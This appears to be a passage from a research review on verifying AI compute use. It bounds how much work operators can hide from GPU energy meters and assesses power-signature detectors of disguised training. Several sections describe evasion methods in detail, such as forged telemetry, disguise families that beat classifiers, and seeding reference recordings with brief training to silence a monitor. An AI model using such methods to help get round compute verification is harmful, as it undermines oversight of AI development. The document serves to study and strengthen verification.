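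The small figure for data location probably does not apply to all AI work. Multiplying large matrices uses each number many times after fetching it, which spreads the energy used for fetching over many operations. Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation*, measured nearly 3,000 training runs on six models of chip, including runs with very little reuse. They varied the batch size, the number of examples the chip processes together. With a batch of 1, the A100 was mostly moving data. Increasing the batch to 128 raised its rate of useful computation about 70-fold, while its average power rose only from 189 to 307 W.

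An operator can greatly change how much energy a job uses without trying to deceive anyone. Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, trained the same image classifier twice on a server with eight H100s, with 200 passes through the same data each time. With a batch size of 512, training took over 26 hours and used 123 kilowatt-hours. With a batch size of 4,096, it took about five hours and used 30 kilowatt-hours. Much of the difference comes from the power the server draws even when idle, since the slow run lasted much longer. After subtracting idle power from both runs, the slow one still used about 3.6 times as much energy as the fast one.

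### Spare energy and spare time

Kimpson and colleagues express the verifier's uncertainty as a single number, β, which is the largest amount of hidden work that the power trace cannot rule out, divided by the machine's declared-format capacity. That capacity is the number of operations the chip could perform over the same period at full speed in the format the operator declared. If β is 0.1, the operator could have hidden work equal to a tenth of that capacity and still produced a reading that an honest operator could also have produced.

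The energy and machine time available for hidden work limit β. Both depend on h, the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses.

The energy limit arises because the verifier has to accept any reading that honest work might produce. This includes declared work at its most expensive, with the overhead at its highest. If the declared work actually ran at its cheapest and the overhead was at its lowest, the difference is spare energy. Dividing it by the energy of the cheapest hidden operation gives

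β<sub>energy</sub> = [h · (r<sub>high</sub> − r<sub>low</sub>) + ΔP<sub>0</sub> ÷ F<sub>max</sub>] ÷ r<sub>hidden</sub>

where ΔP<sub>0</sub> is the width of the overhead range and F<sub>max</sub> is the chip's peak speed in the declared format.

Machine time sets a simpler limit. Hidden work can use only the time that declared work leaves free, so

β<sub>time</sub> = (1 − h) · γ

where γ is the chip's peak speed in the hidden format divided by its peak speed in the declared format.

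β is the smaller of the two. More declared work makes the total energy more uncertain but leaves less time for anything else. The operator chooses h, so a cautious verifier has to assume the value at which β is largest, which is where the two limits meet.

For their main example, Kimpson and colleagues assume the operator declares 16-bit work and hides work on 8-bit integers. They also assume the verifier has confirmed the declared format by another method. Confirming the format narrows the declared range from 0.786–19.5 pJ per operation to 1.10–2.19 pJ.

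Kimpson and colleagues measured the energy used by a hidden operation in a separate experiment, because the chip would have drawn its overhead power even without the hidden work. They kept the declared work and the length of the measurement fixed, added increasing amounts of 8-bit work, and recorded how much the energy rose. Each extra operation took 0.53 pJ. They use 0.51 pJ, the lower end of the statistical uncertainty, to avoid underestimating how much an operator could hide. Dividing total energy by total operations would have given a figure about 0.26 pJ higher and made the meter look more effective than it is.

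The overhead range comes from 25 power readings taken while the chip was not calculating. The lowest was 62.9 W, on a cold chip before any program had started, and the highest was 96.2 W, just after heavy work. Allowing 5% for meter error widens the range to 59.8–101.0 W, a width of 41.2 W.

At the A100's peak speeds (312 trillion operations a second in 16-bit formats and 624 trillion in 8-bit integers), γ is 2. The two limits meet when declared work uses about 42% of capacity, or 131 trillion operations a second:

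- The energy of each declared operation is uncertain by 1.09 pJ, which amounts to 143 W. Adding 41.2 W for the overhead gives about 184 W of spare power. At 0.51 pJ each, this is enough for about 361 trillion hidden operations a second.
- The chip is free for the other 58% of the time. At 624 trillion operations a second, it could perform about 362 trillion hidden operations per second on average.

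Apart from rounding, these are the same, and dividing by 312 trillion gives β = 1.16.

The result can exceed one because it compares 8-bit operations with a capacity counted in 16-bit operations. The chip stays within its physical limits and does 8-bit work in its free time, at twice the 16-bit speed. If the hidden work must also be 16-bit, β falls to 0.66. Published peak speeds also overstate how much computing the operator could hide, because in the tests 8-bit work ran only about 25% faster than 16-bit work. At the speeds the chip actually reached, β in the main example is 0.91.

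The calculation may also be too pessimistic, because it assumes that the least energy-intensive declared work, the lowest overhead and the least energy-intensive hidden work can all occur together. Perhaps no real run can achieve this. Kimpson and colleagues therefore tested how much work could be hidden from the meter in practice, and on another A100 they hid work equal to 0.41 of capacity. Declared work was using 21.6% of capacity at the time, so the chip performed nearly twice as many hidden operations as declared ones. The formula gives a maximum of 0.72 at that level of use. The largest amount of hidden work that a meter and a format check would miss on this kind of chip must lie between 0.41 and 1.16.

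The lower figure is enough to show that this combination of checks cannot support a strict limit on computing. A verifier should not treat it as the most that anyone could hide, because it is only the most that one team hid with its own code, and that was only just within the threshold.

A more detailed record of power over time would not change these results. The analysis lets the energy per operation and the overhead vary freely from moment to moment, so only the total energy gives information about the amount of work. Real chips are more constrained, because their power cannot rise or fall arbitrarily fast and their clocks follow rules. Kimpson and colleagues expect that a verifier who modelled these constraints could learn more about the amount of work. They treat identifying the type of work from the power record as a separate problem.

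### What further assumptions achieve

The bound falls as the verifier gains other evidence or can justify more assumptions about the hidden work. Each row of this table keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | β |
|---|---|
| Total energy, and that the declared work ran in its declared format | 1.16 |
| The energy that the declared work needs, from running it again, with the operator's clock and data location observed | 0.34 |
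| That each hidden operation costs at least as much as in two measured pieces of a language model | 0.071 |
| That the chip had a program and data loaded throughout | 0.059 |

Re-execution helps because it lets the verifier measure directly how much energy the declared work uses. The range of 1.10 to 2.19 pJ then shrinks to the difference between the verifier's machine and the operator's. Kimpson and colleagues set this difference at 0.05 pJ per operation. They had repeated their measurements on three more A100s, and the results agreed to within 2–3%. They did not test other chip models, firmware or cooling. If the difference were 0.2 pJ, their illustrative figure for chips from different manufacturers, the bound would be about 0.54 instead of 0.34.

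Four cards are a small sample, and larger surveys have found more variation. *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal* (2022) reports measurements of over 90% of the GPUs in five large computing centres. Nominally identical chips differed in performance by 8% on average and by up to 22%. These figures are for performance, not energy per operation, so they can't be converted directly into a value of β. They do suggest that a verifier should test many chips before relying on 2–3%.

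Enskat and Wiesner's results are more encouraging for a verifier who knows the details of a job. A single straight line for each model of chip predicted power with an average error of around 10%. Fitting a separate line for each combination of chip, number format and batch size reduced the error to about 1%. However, they fitted the lines to honest runs and tested them on the same runs. Even a 1% error can matter when hidden operations use little energy. On an A100 drawing 307 W, a 1% error is about 3 W, enough for 6 trillion operations a second at 0.51 pJ each, or 2% of the chip's 16-bit capacity.

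The larger obstacle to re-execution is that the verifier may not know the clock speed of the operator's chip. A chip's voltage depends on its clock speed, so if the operator's chip ran at a different speed from the verifier's, each operation may have used more or less energy than in the verifier's run, by a factor of up to about 1.5. Kimpson and colleagues calculate that a verifier who can't observe the operator's clock remains at a β of about 1 even after re-executing all the declared work, so obtaining the code and data and running everything again would gain almost nothing.

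The verifier also cannot ask for the clock setting and assume that the chip stayed there. In *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026), an H100 running one steady matrix multiplication varied between about 1,201 and 1,558 MHz as its controls responded to power and temperature. It stayed close to 1,352 MHz most of the time, but nobody was deliberately changing the clock speed.

Kimpson and colleagues suggest three ways to deal with this. The chip could sign its own clock readings, the data centre could lock its clocks as a matter of policy, or an antenna beside the rack could pick up the clock from the chip's electromagnetic emissions, since a circuit radiates at the frequency at which it switches and at multiples of that frequency. The verifier could then look up the voltage in the chip's table of clock speeds and voltages. None of these methods is ready for use. For now,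 the values of 0.34, 0.071 and 0.059 are what a verifier might achieve with better equipment, while the value for existing equipment is around 1.

The figure falls from 0.34 to 0.071 if the hidden operations are assumed to do useful work. The earlier value of 0.51 pJ per operation came from multiplying zeros, which produces nothing an operator would want to hide. Kimpson and colleagues therefore took one layer of Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, converted it to use mostly 8-bit arithmetic, and ran it on real text. Each extra operation used 2.54 pJ in one configuration and 3.21 pJ in another. When they put the lower value, minus its statistical uncertainty, into the formula, the same spare energy was enough for only about a fifth as many hidden operations.

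Two configurations of one layer are weak evidence for a fivefold improvement, although it is reasonable to assume that hidden work must compute something. An operator might have useful work that uses less than 2.53 pJ per operation. Kimpson and colleagues say they have not established a minimum energy for useful computing, so 0.071 applies only to work that uses at least as much energy per operation as the work they measured.

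The last step narrows the range of possible overhead. A working chip has a program and data loaded, so its overhead cannot be as low as a cold chip's. Leaving out the cold readings reduces the width from 41.2 to 31.3 W and the bound to 0.059. Uncertainty about the overhead still accounts for about 70% of what remains. If a trusted instrument at the site measured the overhead directly, the bound would fall to 0.030.

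Another way to restrict the hidden work is by number format. Kimpson and colleagues consider 8-bit integers unsuitable for training a leading model from scratch, and expect an operator who secretly trained one to use a 16-bit format. A verifier worried only about such training could use 0.23 instead of 0.34 after re-execution. This restriction can't be combined with the one based on the Pythia layer, because both replace the same number in the formula.

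### The accuracy of Nvidia's power readings

Kimpson and colleagues read the A100's own energy counter, which adds up the energy used in thousandths of a joule, instead of using an external power meter. Falsified readings are not a concern in a laboratory, where the researchers control the chip and have no reason to falsify them. The counter's accuracy is uncertain, however, because Nvidia publishes no accuracy figure for it on this chip. The 5% allowance in the calculation comes from Nvidia's documentation for power readings on two much older generations, Fermi and Kepler.

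The most thorough test of these sensors is in *Part-time Power Measurements* (Yang, Adámek and Armour, 2023), a preprint of a paper presented at a supercomputing conference in 2024. They examined more than 70 Nvidia GPUs and, for those they could physically reach, compared the sensors' readings with an external meter's. Nvidia's documentation gave an error of ±5 W, but they found that the error was proportional to the power drawn and usually within 5% of it. For an H100 drawing 700 W, 5% is 35 W.

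This kind of error is fairly easy to correct. Yang and colleagues found that each card's readings followed the true power in an almost perfectly straight line, and correcting for that line removed nearly all of the remaining error in their energy measurements. But the slope differed from card to card with no clear pattern by model or manufacturer, so a verifier would have to calibrate every card separately. The errors might cancel out across thousands of cards, though Yang and colleagues note that this is not guaranteed.

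Gaps between measurements cause more trouble. On the A100 and H100, the power reading updates about every 100 milliseconds but averages only 25 of them, so power drawn during the other 75 does not affect it. When Yang and colleagues ran nine ordinary programs once each and used the uncorrected readings, the energy figures were wrong by 39% on average. Repeating each program, varying the timing and discarding the start of each measurement reduced the average error to about 5%. According to *PowerSensor3* (2025), such problems have forced researchers to lengthen their test programs by several orders of magnitude to collect enough readings.

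It isn't clear whether the energy counter has the same gaps. *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* (2026) assumes it does, and therefore takes the median of 30 repetitions of about two seconds each. In *MelT* (2026), the counter agreed to within 1.0% with an estimate from separate power readings. This supports the counter's arithmetic more than its accuracy, because both figures presumably come from the same sensor and would share its errors. Kimpson and colleagues measured steady work for about 1.5 seconds at a time. Gaps of 75 milliseconds should matter little for such work, but they could matter more in a data centre where the load keeps changing.

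The software that collects the readings can introduce further errors. For *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* (2025), Kocher, Wassermann and colleagues connected a calibrated meter to a server with four H100s and trained hundreds of small image models on one of them. For single passes through the training data, the correlation between the meter's energy figures and those from nvidia-smi, Nvidia's standard command-line tool, was only 0.64, where 1 would be a perfect match. The tool recorded ten readings or fewer in 39% of the passes, although a pass lasted nearly 12 seconds on average. The correlation rose to 0.99 over complete training runs, and also for single passes when they collected the readings directly from the software library that nvidia-smi is built on.

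A high correlation does not mean that a reading is correct, since a sensor that always reads 5% too high can correlate perfectly with the truth. Enskat and Wiesner also found a very close straight-line relationship when they compared readings from two GPU models with those from external meters. The two sets of readings differed by a constant amount, which they attribute to the rest of the computer.

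A reading labelled as GPU power may cover different hardware on different products. The GH200 combines a GPU and a CPU in one module. Yang and colleagues found that its "instant" GPU reading included the CPU and sampled GPU activity for only 20 milliseconds in every 100. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that the whole GH200 module used 1.125 times as much energy as its GPU and attached memory. The whole package of the GB10, a smaller Nvidia product, used 1.69 times as much as its GPU alone. A verifier who applied one product's conversion rate to another could make an error far larger than the 5% allowance for the sensor.

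### From one chip to a data centre

With an external meter, the verifier would not have to rely on the chip's counter, but the meter would also record electricity that the counter leaves out. A meter on a server's power supply includes the fans, ordinary processors, memory and losses in converting the current. The two readings are only loosely related. In *Fine-Grained Energy Prediction For Parallellized LLM Inference With PIE-P* (2025), predictions of a whole system's energy from GPU readings alone were wrong by 28.5% to 44.2% on average, depending on the AI model.

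This extra equipment makes the overhead larger and harder to predict. The idle server that Latif and colleagues measured drew 1.86 kW, or about 230 W for each of its eight H100s, whereas the A100's own counter never showed more than 96.2 W of overhead. A large overhead would be harmless if it were constant, but Kocher and colleagues found that it varies with load. The part of their server's power that no internal sensor measured rose from 783 W when idle to 941 W when the processors and memory were under heavy load. The difference is about 40 W for each of the server's four GPUs, almost as wide as the whole overhead range in the A100 example. Adding 40 W to the overhead range in the last row of the table would raise β from 0.059 to about 0.11. This estimate is rough because it combines measurements from two different chips.

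Measuring a server's maximum power draw is more reliable than using the manufacturer's rating. The server that Latif and colleagues tested was rated at 10.2 kW but drew only about 8.4 kW when they pushed its GPUs and processors as hard as they could. A verifier who assumed that the server draws 10.2 kW when fully busy would wrongly conclude from a reading of 8.4 kW that it had spare capacity.

Kimpson and colleagues do not give a bound for a whole data centre, and they leave open how to calculate the worst case. Each chip has its own limits on energy and time, so the amount that could stay hidden depends on how the operator divides the declared work among the chips. Their measurements also come from one model of chip, running one version of its software, in one cluster. The formula should apply to other chips, but its inputs would have to be measured again. *Matching Workloads to Blackwell*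 (2026) compares the B200 and B300, which have power limits of 1,000 and 1,100 W, and 5% of either limit is more than the A100's entire overhead range of 41.2 W.

If the single-chip figures carried over to a site with 100,000 A100s and a capacity of about 10<sup>27</sup> operations a year, a β of 0.41 would leave room for about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> hidden operations a year, four times the old American reporting threshold. If every assumption in the table also held, a β of 0.059 would leave room for about 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> a year. That is below the old threshold but enough for a hidden run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the threshold Anthropic now recommends, about every two months.

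## Whether a chip's electrical signal shows what kind of work it is doing

The limits on hidden work calculated so far are based on total energy use, not on how power varies over time. Training and inference put a chip through different sequences of activity, so a verifier might use the power pattern to recognise a training run at a site that had declared only inference, even without knowing the number of operations.

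Three experiments published in 2026 tested whether real chips' electrical signals show what kind of work they are doing. They suggest that ordinary training is easy to recognise, and that most disguised training is too if the detector has learned from similar disguises or from good recordings of the permitted work. There is less evidence that detectors can recognise disguises nobody anticipated, and least for disguises designed by operators who studied the detector first.

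### Why training and inference look different

In *LLM-PowerTrace*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) recorded the power draw of several Nvidia chip models ten times a second during 1,788 training runs and 405 inference runs. All the training runs were fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further, but fine-tuning involves the same steps as training from scratch.

A training run repeats one cycle many times. In the forward pass, the chip runs the model on a batch of examples. In the backward pass, it works out how a small change in each parameter would alter the model's error. After one or more batches it updates the parameters, and the cycle starts again. Most of the arithmetic is matrix multiplication. For a typical layer with inputs X and parameters W, the forward pass needs one multiplication to produce the output Y:

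Y = XW

The backward pass needs two:

G<sub>X</sub> = G<sub>Y</sub>W<sup>T</sup> and G<sub>W</sub> = X<sup>T</sup>G<sub>Y</sub>

Here G<sub>Y</sub>, G<sub>X</sub> and G<sub>W</sub> are the rates at which the error changes with the output, the inputs and the parameters, and T means the matrix's rows and columns are swapped. The chip passes G<sub>X</sub> back to the previous layer and uses G<sub>W</sub> to update this layer's parameters.

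In Wang and colleagues' traces, the forward pass is a short stretch of high power and the backward pass is a longer, more uneven one. The weight update needs little arithmetic but a lot of reading and writing in memory, so the chip draws less current. Gargiulo and Kulp found in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) that this brief low-power phase helps more than any other feature to identify training. Power also drops whenever the chip stops to save a copy of the model.

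Unlike training, inference has no backward pass or update. The chip first processes all the prompt's tokens (the words and word fragments a language model works with) at once, which keeps the arithmetic circuits busy and power high. It then generates the answer one token at a time. For each token it must fetch the model's parameters from memory again, so the arithmetic circuits are less active and power is lower. This second phase usually lasts longer. Under continuous load, power moves between these two levels without dropping to idle, whereas in training it drops to idle when the chip saves a copy of the model.

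A verifier can't rely on average levels, because reading a prompt is almost the same calculation as a forward pass in training. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, ran work other than training on an H100 in 286 configurations chosen to be difficult cases. In 101 of them (35%), the number of operations per byte moved to or from memory fell within the range for training. Rahman and Tajdari concluded that a detector has to use changes over time.

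The training cycle's effect on power can be faint on a single chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that the cycle altered the power of a fully loaded A100 by only a few watts out of about 370, or roughly 0.4%. The cycle should be much more visible in a large cluster, where all the chips slow down together to exchange results.

### Three experiments compared

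Rahman and Tajdari built a classifier that learns from labelled examples to tell training from other work, as did Gargiulo and Kulp. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead built a signature check, which learns only from recordings of permitted work. Scher and Thiergart had proposed this kind of check earlier.

| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson |
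|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | The chip's own telemetry | Current probe on the chip's power cable | Current probe on the chip's power cable |
| Measurements per second | 1 | About 10 million | About 200,000 |
| Chips | Nine Nvidia models, up to eight chips at once | One H200 | One H200 |
| Recordings | 1,404 runs, about 117 chip-hours | 930 ordinary and 680 disguised, five seconds each | 62 runs, 23.4 hours |
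| Largest model trained | 70 billion parameters | 21 billion | 168 million |
| Detector learns from | Permitted and prohibited work | Permitted and prohibited work | Permitted work only |

### A classifier that uses the chip's own readings

Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that recent Nvidia chips already provide through standard software: how busy the processor and its memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data passing in each direction between the chip and the rest of the computer. Collecting these readings once a second does not noticeably slow the chip, and they contain no direct information about the model or its data.

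Of the 1,404 runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were idle chips or other work, such as scientific simulation and cryptocurrency mining. Almost half of the training runs were disguised. Rahman and Tajdari calculated 166 statistics from each 30 seconds of readings and gave them to a random forest, a set of decision trees that each apply a series of yes-or-no tests and then vote.

The forest correctly identified whether a chip was training 98.2% of the time. This figure covers the whole collection, including the disguised runs, although the forest had generally learned from other runs of the same disguises. When Rahman and Tajdari trained it on eight chip models and tested it on the ninth, it was right at least 99.4% of the time. This was a better test of how it handles new chips than new software, because many of the same programs had run on the other eight models.

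The random forest missed 1.1% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work as training. If that false-alarm rate applied to every 30-second window, one chip running honest inference would cause about 88 false alarms a day. A real monitor would presumably require several flags in a row, but this helps only if the errors are scattered. If they come from a few unusual kinds of honest work, an operator who runs that work will trigger them each time.

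Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari designed ways to hide AI training from a detector, then retrained the detector on them. They tried 20 families of disguise. Some changed how hard the chip worked or how much memory it used, some imitated other programs, and some mixed training with permitted work. A detector trained only on ordinary work did badly and missed one family completely. After training on examples of a disguise, the detector caught every run that used it.

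An operator with something to hide would not supply examples of its disguises, so the more useful test is the one in which Rahman and Tajdari left each family of disguises out of the detector's training in turn. Detection averaged 92.2% and stayed above 90% for 15 of the 20 families. It stayed above 99% for all the disguises that spread training over several chips. Detection was worst in the last round, when the disguiser could examine the previous round's detector. It averaged 87% for one of the last round's two families and 43% for the other.

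Rahman and Tajdari describe the last round as a disaster scenario, comparable to a developer stealing the classifier from the regulator. That description seems right for a national regulator that can keep its methods secret. In a treaty between rival states, each side would probably insist on inspecting any detector used against it, much as Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on an open design for meters. The operator would then have the classifier from the start, so the relevant range would be 43–87%.

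They also give a reason to expect that verifiers will eventually be able to detect disguised training. Since the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, training on a given number of tokens takes about three times as much energy as running inference on them. An operator cannot remove this difference and still do the training. The argument is sound, but it helps a verifier only if someone has confirmed how many tokens the chip processed. An operator that falsely declared three million tokens of inference could have trained on one million and used about the same energy. A verifier could not detect this from power readings, but might detect it by re-running the declared work.

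### The plug meter and the problem of forged readings

Rahman and Tajdari checked the chip's power readings against an external meter for 49 of the workloads, all on one desktop computer with a consumer graphics card. The meter was an ordinary smart plug. Over 3,698 seconds of undisguised work, the best straight-line fit was

wall power ≈ 0.97 × reported GPU power + 76 W

The slope is close to 1, so an extra watt reported by the chip corresponded to about an extra watt at the wall. Power supplies lose some electricity, which should make the slope slightly more than 1, but the readings were widely scattered, typically differing from the line by about 38 W. With this much scatter, a plug meter could expose a crude forgery but not a small one.

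The plug was more useful for finding work outside the GPU. The rest of the computer drew 68–80 W during ordinary AI and scientific work, but 180–230 W under several of the disguises, because hiding the training kept the main processor busy. The GPU's telemetry did not show this extra power use, so the second meter was valuable. However, someone who knew about the plug might have chosen a different disguise.

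The rest of the study depends on the assumption that nobody can forge the readings, as Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge. The protected read paths and attested software needed to ensure this do not yet exist. Until they do, an operator could train a model on the chip while sending the verifier readings recorded during inference, and improving the classifier would not help. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) explores timing and memory measurements for settings in which neither the computer nor the chip can be trusted.

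The assumption is reasonable when a cloud provider wants to know whether a customer is secretly training a model, because the provider can read the telemetry on its own machines and the customer does not control the hardware or the software that manages it. In that case, the 92.2% average is probably a fair guide to present performance against unfamiliar ways of disguising training. That average does not apply to an operator that owns the building.

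### A classifier that uses a current probe

Gargiulo and Kulp avoided the problem of forged telemetry by clamping a flexible coil around an H200's auxiliary power cable to measure the current from outside. When the current changes, so does the magnetic field around the cable, which produces a voltage in the coil. The probe therefore needs no electrical connection and does not rely on the chip's software.

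The coil does not register steady current or fluctuations slower than about 34 cycles a second, so it cannot measure how much energy the chip used. It can only complement the energy meter described in the previous section.

Gargiulo and Kulp's ordinary recordings include 680 traces from 17 open language models, each recorded ten times during inference and ten times in each of three kinds of training. Another 250 traces come from an idle chip and 24 other non-AI workloads. They calculated 30 features from each five-second trace. Most of these describe how the signal's strength is spread across frequencies, and none depends on the absolute size of the current. They then used two random forests to classify the traces, one to separate AI from other work and the other to separate training from inference.

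The forests were right 97% of the time on models they had not been trained on. Always guessing the most common of the three categories would have been right 55% of the time. Accuracy was still about 95% when the signal was sampled 256 times less often, because nearly all of the signal lies below 20,000 cycles a second. A verifier could therefore use much cheaper recording equipment.

However, "inference" in this study means only reading prompts. The models generated no text, although a chip that serves customers spends much of its time generating it. Text generation looks less like training than prompt-reading does, so leaving it out may have made the test harder. Even so, the 97% figure is weak evidence of how often false alarms would occur at a working inference site.

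Gargiulo and Kulp then recorded four kinds of disguise on all 17 models. As in the telemetry study, they trained the detector on three kinds and tested it on the fourth. It caught at least 99% of three of them. The fourth hid a limited form of training, which updates only a small fraction of the parameters, in a long stretch of inference. The detector caught somewhere between 48% and 88% of these runs. (The range is a statistical confidence interval that reflects differences among the models.)

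The forests used features calculated over the whole five seconds, and the update took up about 1% of that time. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore added a rule to detect the update itself, which appears as a brief, deep dip in current with most of its strength at low frequencies. With this rule, the detection rate for the fourth disguise rose to at least 98%.

This is an impressive recovery, and it relies on a phase that every training run has in some form. But Gargiulo and Kulp wrote the rule after they knew which disguise had beaten the detector, so their knowledge of that disguise shaped the rule even though the forests were not trained on it. They also set the rule's threshold so that it would add no false alarms on their own recordings, but it did add some when they set it on some of the recordings and tested it on the rest. The 98% shows that a verifier can quickly repair a known weakness,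 but it is much weaker evidence that the rule would catch a disguise an operator designed to evade it.

### The measured cost of disguise

Disguising the work slowed training down. Gargiulo and Kulp measured the loss on four of the models as

penalty = 1 − (tokens per second in disguise ÷ tokens per second in ordinary training)

The disguises cut training speed by 28% to 69%, so the same amount of training takes 1.4 to 3.3 times as long. They therefore added between 39% and about 226% to the cost, compared with the roughly 20% that Scher and Thiergart had guessed.

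These figures come from disguises that mostly failed, so they do not show what an effective disguise would require. They also do not set a minimum, because Gargiulo and Kulp did not search for the least demanding way to hide the work. Kimpson and colleagues point out that all four disguises added or substituted work. In their simulations of a whole data centre, they found one kind of disguise that did not reduce throughput, although it made the model learn less from each token.

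The penalties also seem to depend on the model. Two of the disguises had penalties of 56% and 69% on the smallest of the four models but only 28% and 34% on the largest. The largest also has a different design, in which each token uses only some of the parameters, so size may not be the reason. If size is the reason, the penalties could be considerably smaller for the models that regulators care most about.

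A penalty of this size would matter to a company that competes on cost, though perhaps not to a determined state. Rahman and Tajdari call disguise economically unviable for the largest models, but they did not measure what their own disguises cost.

### Comparing a chip with its declaration

Kimpson's signature check looks for departures from the declared work rather than trying to recognise training. In this experiment, the declared work was reading prompts, generating text and standing idle. Kimpson used an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits a set of recordings at random points. Unusual recordings take fewer splits to separate from the rest. This gives each five-second window a score, and the detector flags windows whose score exceeds a threshold. Kimpson set the threshold to flag 5% of a separate set of recordings of declared work.

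The forest was fitted without any examples of training, yet it flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained hidden training for each of the five kinds of disguise tested. The disguises either mixed training with declared inference or changed the timing or power of the training. On a separate test day, the forest flagged 0.6% of the windows of honest text generation and 0.1% of the idle windows.

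Kimpson also ran the detector continuously over that day's recordings, with an alarm that started when three of five successive windows were over the threshold. The recordings contained 192 episodes of training hidden in inference, lasting from five seconds to four minutes. Kimpson excluded four that the recording cut short and counted the other 188 as detected, including 47 in which an alarm was already on when the episode began. The median delay between the start of training and a new alarm was 3.0 seconds. All the episodes used the same one of the five disguises, so the test doesn't show how well continuous monitoring works against the other four.

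The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. Most of that time was idle, and only 28 minutes were text generation. The monitor raised no false alarms in those 28 minutes, but the true rate during text generation could still be as high as six an hour. Even one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean about 11,000 an hour at a site with 100,000 chips. A verifier there would have to combine evidence from many chips before sending anyone to investigate.

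Kimpson trained a classifier on the same chip for comparison, and it did nearly as well. It too found all 188 episodes, and it was weak against only one kind of disguise, where it caught 76% of windows in the worst run. The argument for the signature check is therefore that the verifier does not have to guess in advance how an operator might hide training, not that it detects more.

A classifier trained on data from elsewhere did much worse. Kimpson rebuilt the two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's detector from their published data and applied them to his own recordings. The version trained on disguises caught all the runs in which training and inference shared the chip, but it also labelled every window of honest prompt-reading as training. The version trained without disguises made that mistake only 2.4% of the time, but it missed one of the hidden runs completely. Differences in equipment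 may explain part of this, but the rebuilt detector was also less accurate than the original on Gargiulo and Kulp's own recordings (91% against 97%). A verifier could not have told from either version which error to expect. Scher and Thiergart's doubts about moving a classifier from one country's chips to another's seem justified.

### Loud and silent failures

The signature check uses two sets of reference recordings. One set is used to train the detector to recognize declared work, and the verifier uses the other to set the threshold. Kimpson left recordings out of these sets, or added others, to find out how the check fails.

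Some failures make the monitor raise alarms on honest work. When Kimpson left idle time and prompt-reading out of both sets, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the chip's honest idle time. Such a monitor is useless, but the fault is obvious, and inspectors can go back and record the missing work.

A silent failure is more dangerous, because the monitor misses hidden training and raises no alarm on honest work. Kimpson produced one by leaving idle time out of the learning set but keeping it in the threshold set. The detector then scored idle time as highly unusual, which pushed the threshold above most of the idle recordings and above the hidden training as well. The monitor missed all 188 episodes of hidden training and, like the working monitor, raised no alarms during honest text generation. An inspector could make the same mistake by accident.

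An operator could also cause a silent failure deliberately by briefly training a model while the inspectors are recording. Kimpson's threshold set contained 340 windows, or about 28 minutes. Adding 18 windows of training, a minute and a half, reduced detection of the hidden run that most resembled declared work from 100% to zero. When training made up 7% of the learning set, the monitor stopped flagging ordinary full training entirely.

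Kimpson concludes that the verifier has to witness the recordings and make sure that the chip does only declared work while they are made. This makes the method somewhat circular, because a check meant to reveal hidden training can be set up only if the verifier can already rule out hidden training by some other means. The method can still work, because watching a chip very closely for a few hours is easier than doing so for years. But the whole method then depends on solving one of Scher and Thiergart's open problems, how inspectors can confirm that the code they are shown is the code that runs. Kimpson compares this with a problem in nuclear disarmament, where inspectors may be able to compare a warhead with a template but first need to know that the template is a real warhead.

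The verifier can test a monitor that raises suspiciously few alarms by running known training on the chip. This would have immediately exposed the threshold that was wrong because of the idle recordings, since the monitor flagged only 0.17% of such training. After the operator's minute and a half of training, however, the monitor would have passed a test with ordinary training, because it still flagged more than 99% of it and missed only the hidden run that looked most like inference. The verifier therefore needs test cases that resemble declared work as closely as a good disguise would. Someone has to think of those disguises, so the method loses part of its main advantage.

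Reference recordings also have to cover more than one day. A reference that Kimpson made from a few minutes of text generation wrongly flagged 29% of text generation on other days. The full reference, with recordings from several sessions, wrongly flagged 5 of 850 windows of text generation over five days. This is a first answer to Scher and Thiergart's question about how much signatures drift, but five days is short compared with an agreement that might last for years.

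### What an alarm establishes

Unlike a classifier's alarm, which indicates training, an alarm from the signature check indicates only that the work is undeclared. Kimpson's monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time when the chip ran undeclared non-AI work. Its scores for that work were in the same range as its scores for hidden training, so a higher score does not make training more likely.

Whether this is a weakness depends on the rule. If an agreement requires operators to declare everything they run, undeclared work already breaks it, and the check measures the right thing. If the rule restricts only training, most alarms might turn out to be caused by software updates or engineers' experiments. Kimpson would treat an alarm the way nuclear inspectors treat an anomaly, as a reason to ask questions rather than as proof of a violation.

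A classifier's alarm also doesn't prove that a chip has produced a trained model. A chip can go through every step of training and then discard the updated parameters, and Kimpson's check flagged such a run just as it flagged real training. Kimpson and colleagues argue that even a probe taking ten million samples a second could not tell the two apart, because the chip performs the update in both cases. An operator has little reason to waste its chips this way, so in practice this ambiguity matters less than the chance that some ordinary program has a rhythm similar to training's.

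### From one chip to a working data centre

The three experiments used at most eight chips at a time, and both studies with an external probe used a single H200. Large training runs use thousands of chips. The detectors might do better at that scale, since chips that train together must also exchange data in recognisable patterns, and Rahman and Tajdari found multi-chip training harder to hide. But a probe on every chip would be expensive, and Kimpson did not test whether one probe could cover several chips.

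The models were also small. Kimpson's had 168 million parameters, several thousand times fewer than a model with a trillion. A larger model changes the length of each phase and the balance between calculation and memory, so the same features and thresholds may not work. The verifier could record new signatures for a larger model but would have to test how distinct they are.

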